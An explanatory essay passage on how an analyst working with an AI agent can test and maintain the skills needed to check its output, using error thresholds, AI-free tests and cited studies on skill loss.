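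The analyst can set an error threshold before testing. If 57 of the 60 figures from three early tests are right, the starting accuracy is about 95%. At that rate, the analyst would get three or more out of 20 wrong about 8% of the time by chance, so three errors are a reason to repeat the test a week later with new tables of similar difficulty. Three or more errors on both tests would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the analyst should then read the trade tables by hand for a month before testing again.

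This rule can miss a real decline. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, a single test would produce three or more errors only about 60% of the time. For a skill whose failure would be expensive, it makes sense to start practising after the first bad result, since unnecessary practice would take only a few hours. The analyst should also record the time taken, because someone who now needs 80 minutes to get the same score has lost some of the skill too.

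On Codeforces, a programming contest site where nobody enforces a ban on AI, practice records alone couldn't reliably separate programmers who used AI instead of practicing from those who used it in addition to practicing. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that AI-free contests help to tell the two groups apart. An employer can use AI-free tests in a similar way.

### A skill the worker will never need again

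Testing a skill seems pointless if the worker will never again use it without AI. If the agent formats every chart and the analyst can see at a glance whether a chart is right, losing the ability to format one by hand does no harm. If the analyst did need the skill again, they could relearn it in an afternoon.

Checking is different, because the analyst can't rely on the agent to find errors it has already missed. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz, which tested whether programmers could find errors, read code and understand the library's concepts. People need all of these skills to supervise an AI. They left out writing code, partly because anyone can correct a slip in syntax with a web search or a question to an AI.

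People may learn to check work by doing it. The programmers who worked without AI were better at finding errors, probably because they had made some while writing code. Similarly, an analyst who extracts figures by hand learns where each office puts its revisions and which units it uses. Even if the analyst never needs to extract figures again, they may still need this knowledge.

It isn't yet clear which skills are linked in this way. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they worked with AI, they broke large problems into parts and stepped through code line by line less often. The researchers say they don't know whether breaking problems into parts also matters for directing an AI.

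Checking claims with an AI's help may not be enough to maintain the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people judged claims more accurately with AI, but their accuracy without it did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Over several weeks, they became less accurate at judging new claims immediately after using the AI.

The analyst can settle the question for their own work by dropping the extraction test but keeping the one with planted errors. If they still catch the errors after six months without extracting a figure by hand, they can safely let their extraction skill lapse. If they start missing errors, they should go back to extracting one table a week by hand and see whether their checking recovers.
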